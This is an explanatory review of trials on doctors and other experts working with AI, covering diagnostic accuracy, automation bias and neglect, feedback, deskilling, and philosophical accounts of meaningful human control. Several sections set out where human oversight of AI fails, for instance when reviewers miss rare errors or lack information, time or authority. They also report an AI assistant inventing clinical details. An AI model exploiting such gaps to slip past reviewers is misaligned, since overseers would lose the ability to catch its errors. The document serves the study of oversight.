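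In the best-known trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to work through written cases drawn from a set of only six. Some could use GPT-4, while the others had only conventional reference sources. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

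GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez, and O'Sullivan and colleagues report that it beat the physicians by 16 percentage points. Yet having access to GPT-4 hardly improved the physicians' scores. Without the AI-alone result, the trial would have suggested that GPT-4 was of little use on these cases.

AI assistance had a clearer benefit in a trial in nephrology, the treatment of kidney disease. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them nephrologists. Doctors in the AI group first answered alone, then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

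Doctors without AI were right in 37.2% of cases and doctors with it in 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1%. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor corrected the answer in 85 of 178 cases. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. Doctors with AI were therefore less accurate than GPT-5 alone mainly because they left their own mistakes uncorrected.

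Before seeing any suggestions, the AI group was right in 25.4% of cases, well below the 37.2% in the group that never saw them. The doctors in the AI group may have been weaker, or they may have put less effort into a first answer knowing they could change it. Either way, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% probably overstates the benefit, and the comparison between the two groups is more reliable.

Bentegeac and colleagues also summarise a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested two ways for doctors and an AI to work on a diagnosis together. The table compares the three trials. Its last column shows how far the AI moved doctors from their unaided score towards the AI's own score.

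| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Two ways of working together (2026) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Nephrology (2026) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

In all three trials, doctors working with the AI were between 5 and 20 points less accurate than the AI alone. They would have matched its accuracy by copying its answers. This fits the average result of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, where adding a person to a stronger AI usually lowered performance.

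### Simulated consultations

Doctors have to ask the right questions in a real consultation, whereas written cases give them the relevant facts in advance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors each speak to 20 patients simulated by a language model.

In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors had no help. As in the nephrology trial, a consultation counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Adjusted accuracy was 62.3% without the assistant and 74.6% with it. For the doctor's first choice alone, the figures were 47.8% and 57.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

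The researchers also compared the doctors' diagnoses with the assistant's own and found no significant difference in accuracy, whether or not the doctors could see its suggestions. The result was too imprecise to show that they were equally good, because the odds of a correct answer for doctors with the assistant could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times those for the assistant alone. The assistant also had to rely on the questions that the doctor asked, so the study didn't test it entirely without a doctor's involvement.

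The assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the quarter of cases that unaided doctors found hardest, but accuracy fell by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of how the researchers classified the cases. They counted a case as hard if the unaided doctors in this same trial had done badly on it. Some of those doctors would have done badly by chance, which makes the assisted group look better on the hard cases. Chance also makes the assisted group look worse on the easy ones. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

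One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. Versions of GPT-4o also powered the simulated patient and the assistant. The researchers kept the two separate, but a model may be better at interpreting a patient played by a similar model than at interpreting a real person.

### Scans with a short case history

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases, which combined a short description with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different forms.

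| Form of advice | Effect on radiologists' accuracy | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for its first choice, 80% for any of the five |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (significant) | 80% |

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists. With only 20 cases, the difference between 75% and 80% is one case, so these figures are a very rough measure of GPT-4's ability.

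Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses, so part of the 12.2-point gain may have come from better advice instead of a better explanation. The step-by-step group still did better than the other two AI groups after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But its advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three.

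### Real patient records

Of the language-model trials described here in detail, only the cardiology trial by O'Sullivan and colleagues used a consecutive series of real patients. It covered the records of 107 people referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. For each patient, one general cardiologist wrote an assessment alone and another wrote one with help from AMIE, a medical system from Google. Specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which.

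The specialists preferred the AI-assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unaided one for 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unaided ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of assisted assessments and 37.4% of unaided ones.

AMIE wrote its own assessment of every patient, but the trial had no AI-alone arm in which specialists rated those assessments alongside the others, so it can't show whether the cardiologists improved them. The cardiologists reported that AMIE's help contained a clinically significant invented detail in 6.5% of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues plausibly conclude that human oversight is valuable because cardiologists usually noticed these inventions.

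### Why the results differ

Sánchez concludes that AI helps with well-defined detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The evidence for detection is strong and extends beyond mammograms. In two randomised trials of colonoscopy (examination of the bowel with a camera), software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. One likely reason is that a doctor can immediately check the place the software has marked.

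But only the 2024 GPT-4 trial supports the conclusion about open-ended diagnosis. The nephrology trial and the trial by Everett and colleagues both found gains, so doctors can benefit from AI even when the reasoning is open-ended.

Some of the difference comes from what the comparison groups could consult. In the 2024 trial, doctors without GPT-4 could look things up, but those in the nephrology and primary-care trials had no sources to consult. Improving on a doctor with no sources is easier, and is weaker evidence about ordinary practice. This doesn't explain all of the difference, because the comparison group in Everett and colleagues' trial also had conventional resources.

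A more accurate model doesn't always help doctors more. GPT-4 scored 92% alone in the 2024 trial but barely improved doctors' answers, while GPT-5 scored 77.1% on the nephrology cases and helped a great deal. The cases were different, so these results don't compare the two models directly, but the 2024 trial shows that a model can far outscore doctors without improving their answers much. Training may matter too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors first took a course on using AI. Those with AI then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without.

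The type of task may also matter. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases, and GPT-4 improved their overall performance by 6.5%. They take this as a sign that language models may help more with planning treatment than with initial diagnosis. But in that trial, diagnostic decisions improved by 12.1% and management decisions by only 6.1%. O'Sullivan and colleagues' own trial fits the idea better, because the specialists preferred the AI-assisted management plans but rated the diagnoses about equal. Doctors may find it easier to use a checklist of possible tests and treatments than a suggestion that their diagnosis is wrong.

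Written cases probably make AI look better than it would be with patients, because someone has already selected the relevant facts and every case has a diagnosis to find. In MASAI, by contrast, more than 99% of the women had no cancer that screening could detect, so most of the job was clearing healthy people. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat people in 33% of direct comparisons. The models won less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

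The trials also used different kinds of ground truth. In MASAI, laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the cancers. The trials with written cases used the diagnosis supplied with each case. In the primary-care trial, three family doctors decided whether each answer matched that diagnosis, and they agreed closely. The supplied diagnoses are a clear standard, but answers score well only if they match the intended diagnosis, whereas a doctor with a real patient may reasonably keep several possibilities open.

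The cardiology trial's main result was based on the specialists' preferences rather than an answer key. Their comments suggest they liked the assisted assessments partly for being more comprehensive, though they criticised some for excessive detail. As with the raters who train language models, people may prefer a fuller answer even when it isn't more accurate. The lower error rate is better evidence, but it also depends on the specialists' judgement, and the trial didn't measure whether patients would have been healthier.

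## What makes people correct a model's errors or miss them?

Experts often miss a model's errors, even when they have time to check and the information they need is on the screen. They also reject good advice, and fixing one problem can make the other worse. Feedback on past decisions looks promising, but the main evidence for it comes from comparing different studies rather than testing it directly.

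### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two ways over-reliance can happen, using invented examples from breast imaging. In one, the software marks nothing on a mammogram, so a busy radiologist signs the report without looking closely and misses a small tumour. In the other, a radiologist notices suspicious edges on a lesion but drops the concern because the software gave it a low risk score. More time might help the first radiologist, who didn't look for the evidence, but not the second, who saw it and dismissed it.

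Under-reliance gets less attention. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, notes that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. This was the main problem in the nephrology trial, where doctors often kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one from GPT-5 but almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the model.

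Making people more sceptical of a model reduces over-reliance but can lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is right in 800, and a reviewer accepts or reverses each answer.

| Reviewer | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 80% |
| After a warning to be sceptical | 200 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 72% |
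| Better at telling right from wrong | 40 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 88% |

The warning cuts over-reliance by a third, but the reviewer now makes 80 more mistakes in total. If a model is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who rejects an extra 1% of its right answers has to catch an extra 4% of its wrong ones to avoid making more mistakes overall. If the model is right 95% of the time, the reviewer has to catch an extra 19%. A study that reports only how often people accepted wrong advice therefore can't show whether a remedy improved their decisions.

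### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction against their own

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied both failures in 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of two broad kinds of abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probability estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They used the average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists as the ground truth.

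The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average.

Gains and losses cancelled out in that average. The AI helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

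To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. It uses odds, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after seeing the AI = (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ × (radiologist's own odds)ᵈ

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

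For example, suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20% likely, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 10. The odds should then rise to 2.5, or a probability of 71%. With the estimated weights, they rise to only 0.54, or 35%.

The AI sometimes did harm because the radiologists also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both relied on the same X-ray. Giving the prediction too little weight can't explain the harm, because even a small weight would move them in the right direction.

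Suppose 10% of patients have the abnormality, and a radiologist puts the probability at 50% after seeing a faint shadow. The AI gives 30% based on the same shadow. Because 30% is well above the 10% base rate, it looks like new evidence of an abnormality, and the estimated weights would raise the radiologist's estimate from 50% to 59%. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI's probability is lower, so the estimate should probably fall. In the data, seeing an AI probability between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, whereas correct use would have lowered them.

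Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own information. These radiologists gave it too little, which the researchers call automation neglect. They could still make mistakes in particular cases by following the AI.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists had no time limit, and offering some of them a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. About 48% of them did improve with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up research in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, though radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

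The AI in this experiment was an image classifier from 2019 that gave probabilities without reasons, so the estimated weights may not apply to newer systems. But radiologists would still risk counting the evidence twice with a newer model that analyzes the same X-ray they do.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

Radiologists might treat a colleague's opinion in the same way. To isolate the effect of the source, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They labelled the grade as a colleague's for a random half of the teachers and as an AI grader's for the rest.

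The suggested grade was always wrong by three points, and a checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The teachers then entered their own grade. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' grades were from the fair grade.

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
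| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the error on harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22%. It had no significant effect on lenient grades, but the estimate was imprecise and was consistent with anything from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41.

The source of the suggested grade mattered much less than the teachers' general failure to correct it. Even when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, the final grades were 1.4 points from the fair grade when the suggestion was too harsh and 1.9 points when it was too lenient. The experiment had no group without a suggested grade, so part of this gap may reflect disagreement about how many points each answer deserved. Still, people probably check an AI's work with many of the same habits they have when checking each other's.

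Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the AI as competent. This is doubtful because teachers answered questions about competence only after grading, and on average they rated the human grader as more able in both cases. The label had its clearest effect among teachers who were younger, had a higher degree or were confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. If these differences are real, choosing technically confident staff as reviewers could increase over-reliance.

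The checklist made the right grade easy to work out, so the experiment measured willingness to overrule an answer, not the ability to find a hidden error. Real grading is usually harder, and Goulas and colleagues note that this could make teachers rely more on the AI or think more independently.

### Judging the case before seeing the answer

One way to protect a reviewer's own judgement is to ask for it before showing the model's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting advice.

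In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of cognitive forcing, including this one, in an experiment with 199 participants. As a group, the three forms reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so such designs may be hard to keep in use.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a later, less encouraging experiment, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%.

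The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without being asked that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall, and in the final stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The AI was always wrong in that stage, so someone who always followed it would have scored zero. The physicians must have overruled it more often than not, even though most didn't report that it had got worse. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the final stage, which may have made the cases harder to judge, so some of the mistakes may have had little to do with trusting the AI.

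This may also explain why judging first didn't help. Judging first can stop people from giving up a good answer, but it commits them to a bad one if their own evidence is misleading. The 13-point gap could also be chance, since only 48 physicians were divided between the two groups. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice.

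Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can also lead people to rely on that advice too little. In the nephrology trial, the doctors who kept their wrong answers had all given them before seeing GPT-5's suggestions. No group saw the suggestions first, so we can't tell whether the order caused this. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it. The researchers estimated the two errors in weighing advice from these readings and those of another group, so judging first evidently didn't eliminate the errors.

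### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive, even though they should help people catch errors by exposing bad reasoning. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) compared two AI assistants for people screening creative work, one that gave its reasons in words and one that gave none. On subjective criteria, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to follow the assistant that gave reasons. Experts and non-experts responded in the same way.

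More agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, especially on subjective criteria. Lane also found a more useful effect on objective criteria, where screeners who looked more closely at the AI's recommendation to fail an entry overruled it more often, particularly if it came with reasons. An explanation may therefore help people who scrutinise it and mislead those who don't. The comparison doesn't prove this, because people may also look longer at recommendations they already doubt.

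The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning also improved, but part of that gain may have come from better diagnoses by the model. To find out whether an explanation improves judgement, researchers need to attach explanations to both right and wrong answers, then measure separately how often people reject the right ones and accept the wrong ones.

Displaying the model's confidence is another option, but it doesn't always help people judge when to rely on themselves. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw the AI's probabilities, and the uncertain ones made them less accurate. They didn't treat a prediction of 40% as a sign that the AI's output was of little use.

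Hospitals could hide the uncertain predictions and leave those cases to the radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations support a similar scheme, in which the radiologist or the AI decides most cases alone. They estimated its benefit from the experiment's data but did not test it in practice. Radiologists might soon learn that a missing prediction means the AI is uncertain, and draw conclusions from that too. The routing experiments also found that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right, in which case displaying it would help even less.

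### Feedback and training

People can learn when to trust a model only if they find out whether its answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments give participants no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes.

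Only ten of the studies had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The table compares the person and AI together with the better of the two alone, using the same measure as the original analysis.

| Conditions | Number of results | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
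| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made the clearest difference when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations may be useful mainly to people who can learn which kinds tend to come with wrong answers. But both averages for feedback have intervals that include zero, so the table isn't enough to show that feedback makes the combination better than the person or the AI alone.

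It also doesn't establish that feedback caused the difference. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to only a random half of its participants, and the studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks, more motivated participants or a weaker AI. A weaker AI could matter because combinations do better when the person is stronger than the AI. Berger and colleagues added each of the original study's other factors to the analysis in turn, and the direction of the results didn't change. But differences that nobody recorded could still matter, and the 98 results with feedback come from only ten studies.

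People may also score higher simply because they learned to copy a better AI. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies with data on individual cases and found that people moved towards a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals to learn from. Copying a stronger AI only brings the pair up to the AI's level. To do better, people also have to learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

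Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or incomplete. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn about a missed cancer for two years, or at all if the woman goes to another hospital. Berger and colleagues accept that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

The evidence for training people in advance is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists written instructions, a video, figures on the AI's performance and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. The radiologists also had to pass a comprehension test, but they still misjudged how much weight to give the AI. Because everyone received this training, the experiment can't show whether it helped. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module based on the grading experiment, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy didn't reduce over-reliance.

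In the medical trial where doctors first took a course on using AI, they did much better with AI than without it, but the trial doesn't show whether the course helped because it didn't compare doctors who took it with doctors who didn't. Training that lets people practise on cases and see the correct answers might work better than general advice, since they would get feedback as well as instruction.

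### Rare errors and loss of skill

As a model improves, reviewers have fewer errors to find and may become worse at finding them. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If reviewers missed errors at those rates, a model that is wrong on 10% of cases would leave 1.6% wrong after review, and one that is wrong on 1% would leave 0.3%. Fewer errors would remain with the better model, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of them, so anyone who assumed that they still caught 84% would underestimate how many remained. Rarity can't be the only reason that people miss errors, because the failing AI in the heart-sound experiment made mistakes frequently and most of the physicians still didn't report a decline in its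 performance.

Relying on an AI may also erode the skill people need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI for detecting growths at the end of 2021. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

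This was an observational study of records, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the patients, the workload or how carefully doctors searched when they knew the AI was off. According to The Hospitalist, the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but the same pattern would appear if some of those centres had been through an unusually good period beforehand.

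Levartovsky and Kopylov published a reply to the study, as did van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. An editorial on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* and called that study's result a reassuring signal.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

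| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did significantly better with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI changed significantly from the first phase to the last, so using AI had neither given the doctors lasting skills nor made them worse.

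The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Its phases always came in the same order and, for the inexperienced doctors, took about two years, so ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also counted polyps of a certain size, whereas the Polish study counted precancerous growths. For all 13 doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 18% lower and 11% higher than before, so a large loss is unlikely in these clinics but a small one is possible.

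### Which conditions have experimental support

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, giving radiologists clinical histories, which the AI couldn't see, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. The histories helped about as much with the AI as without it, so they made the radiologists more accurate but didn't noticeably improve their use of its advice.

The experiments also suggest that uncertain predictions can make experts less accurate, that an AI label can make people less willing to correct a harsh judgement, and that judging first doesn't reliably protect people from a failing system. Cognitive forcing did reduce over-reliance in the 2021 experiment, so judging first may still help where people have good evidence of their own. Combining feedback with explanations plausibly helps too, with some support across studies, but this needs testing in an experiment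 that randomly assigns who gets feedback.

Giving each reviewer fewer cases might help, but the evidence for it is weaker. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists time to assess a system's outputs among the conditions for effective oversight. None of these experiments varied the number of cases per reviewer. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had no time limit and spent just under three minutes per patient, so extra time alone may not prevent errors in weighing advice. It would be more likely to help people who accept an answer without checking it.

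Neely suggests planting known errors in the work reviewers check and measuring how many they catch. This might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, although that too needs testing. The organisation would also have to count how often reviewers reversed correct answers, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

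## Does a gain in accuracy show that people control the system?

A gain in accuracy doesn't by itself show that people control a system. If reviewers make the results more accurate than the AI's own, their judgement is changing some of the answers, which is part of control. But the gain doesn't show whether anyone could stop the system, would notice if it began to fail, or has to answer for what it does. People can also fully control a system that is often wrong.

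### How the idea began with weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about whether it is enough for a machine to get the answer right. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "entirely legal" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, provided someone could show that its control system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war.

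*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, rejected this reasoning. One principle of the laws of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 argues that nobody can specify where harm becomes excessive, so each case needs a moral judgement. It also argues that the law has force because people repeatedly choose to follow it when they could do otherwise. On this view, a machine that always made the same decisions as a good commander would still be no substitute for one.

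The UK government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that even a fully autonomous weapon would have a person setting some limits on its mission, so the promise meant little without a definition. It proposed three minimum requirements for every attack:

1. The operator and planners have enough information about the target area, the reason the system suggested a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
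2. A person takes a positive action to start the attack.
3. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

Other people soon used the phrase without specifying what humans were supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that it could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over individual attacks. The same ambiguity affects other kinds of AI. A hospital can control whether it uses the liver model without anyone there controlling the model's output for a particular scan.

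### Whether the system responds to human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the slogan into a philosophical account with two conditions, tracking and tracing. They began with Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help a person in danger isn't responding to reasons, and someone who acts because of brainwashing isn't acting through a process of their own.

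Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to both the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the relevant facts, across a range of situations, including hypothetical ones.

This part of the account comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, illustrated here with a tennis match. Federer is beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final when you go to make coffee. When you come back, Federer is serving for the match, so you switch off and conclude that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's match too. Your belief was true, but you would have believed it even if he had lost, so you didn't know it.

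A model can be right in the same accidental way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that always told wolves from huskies correctly in new photographs. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the pictures of wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so its perfect score didn't show that it was responding to the animals.

No system responds to everything that matters, so people have to decide how reliable it must be and whose reasons it should respond to. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, and perhaps not its driver's interpretation of them. The car can then be under human control even when it doesn't do what its driver wants. But people who disagree about which rules should apply may also disagree about whether a system is under control.

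Control doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and she is clearly to blame.

### Whether someone understands the system and answers for it

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible. They don't have to be present when something goes wrong. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for having decided to drink.

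At least one person must have all of this understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for how they use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. In that case, no one meets the condition. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the purpose of meaningful human control is to avoid such "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

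Article 36 and the two philosophers disagree about when people have to exercise control. Article 36 requires a human action to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that commanders could, in principle, keep control through decisions made before deploying a weapon, even if nobody approves each attack, but they doubt that current military procedures are enough. Commanders would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, whether civilians might be nearby, whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether the operators were well trained, and a rule requiring these judgments doesn't make commanders able to make them.

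This disagreement affects what experiments on human review can show. A study in which people review every case tests control directly if control means approving each decision, but it leaves out some of the most important decisions if people can also exercise control through design and deployment.

### What a reviewer needs in practice

Later work has turned these ideas into more practical tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, proposes four: reviewers must have usable information, enough time to consider it, the authority to overrule the system and a practical way to do so. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on work by Sterz and others, add a fifth, willingness. They recommend that nobody review an output if they benefit from its approval, and that organisations remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

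A radiologist can be present for every decision and still fail any of these tests:

| What the reviewer needs | How it could be missing |
|---|---|
| Information | The radiologist sees the model's conclusion but not the scan |
| Time | The hospital allows ten seconds per case |
| Authority | Only a manager can approve a disagreement with the model |
| Ability to intervene | The model has already sent its report to the surgeon |
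| Willingness | The radiologist loses pay for every delay |

A review can become a formality if the reviewer lacks just one thing needed to do it properly. For example, a radiologist with plenty of time and authority still can't catch a tumour the AI missed without seeing the scan.

Checking accuracy after the event is also different from controlling the system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control and say that control takes place in advance or in real time. By that definition, an annual report on a model's accuracy does not give anyone control until someone uses it to change, restrict or withdraw the model.

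Governments often require a human reviewer without asking whether the review works. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) discusses such requirements in US states such as Maryland and Texas, and warns that policymakers may confuse "human presence with human judgment". He recommends testing whether staff can still detect a system's failures after repeated use, and whether they can use their right to overrule it in practice.

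### The best case for inferring control from accuracy

Such tests take effort, and accuracy is something that many organisations already measure. Under the right conditions, it also provides real evidence of control.

Suppose an AI alone is right in 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and in a well-run trial, a reviewer who can change its answers raises that to 900. The reviewer must have corrected 50 more answers than they spoiled. Approving everything would have left the total at 850, and reversing answers at random would probably have lowered it, because most were right to begin with.

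The gain therefore shows that the reviewer could tell some right answers from wrong ones, and had the power, time and motivation to change the result. The final decisions depended on the facts through a person's judgement, which is close to what tracking requires. The gain is better evidence of control than an organisation's assurance that its staff are "in control".

A gain in accuracy can show that people control the system only if it is measured against the AI working alone. Suppose a radiologist is right 70% of the time without help and then copies every answer from an AI that is right 85% of the time. The radiologist's accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, even though their own judgement no longer affects any decision. Most studies don't test the AI alone, so the gains they report could come from reviewers who simply copy its answers.

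The absence of a gain doesn't prove that people lack control either. A reviewer can have every power they need but find nothing to correct because the model made no mistakes in the trial. They can also use their powers badly and make the results less accurate.

### Why the inference often fails

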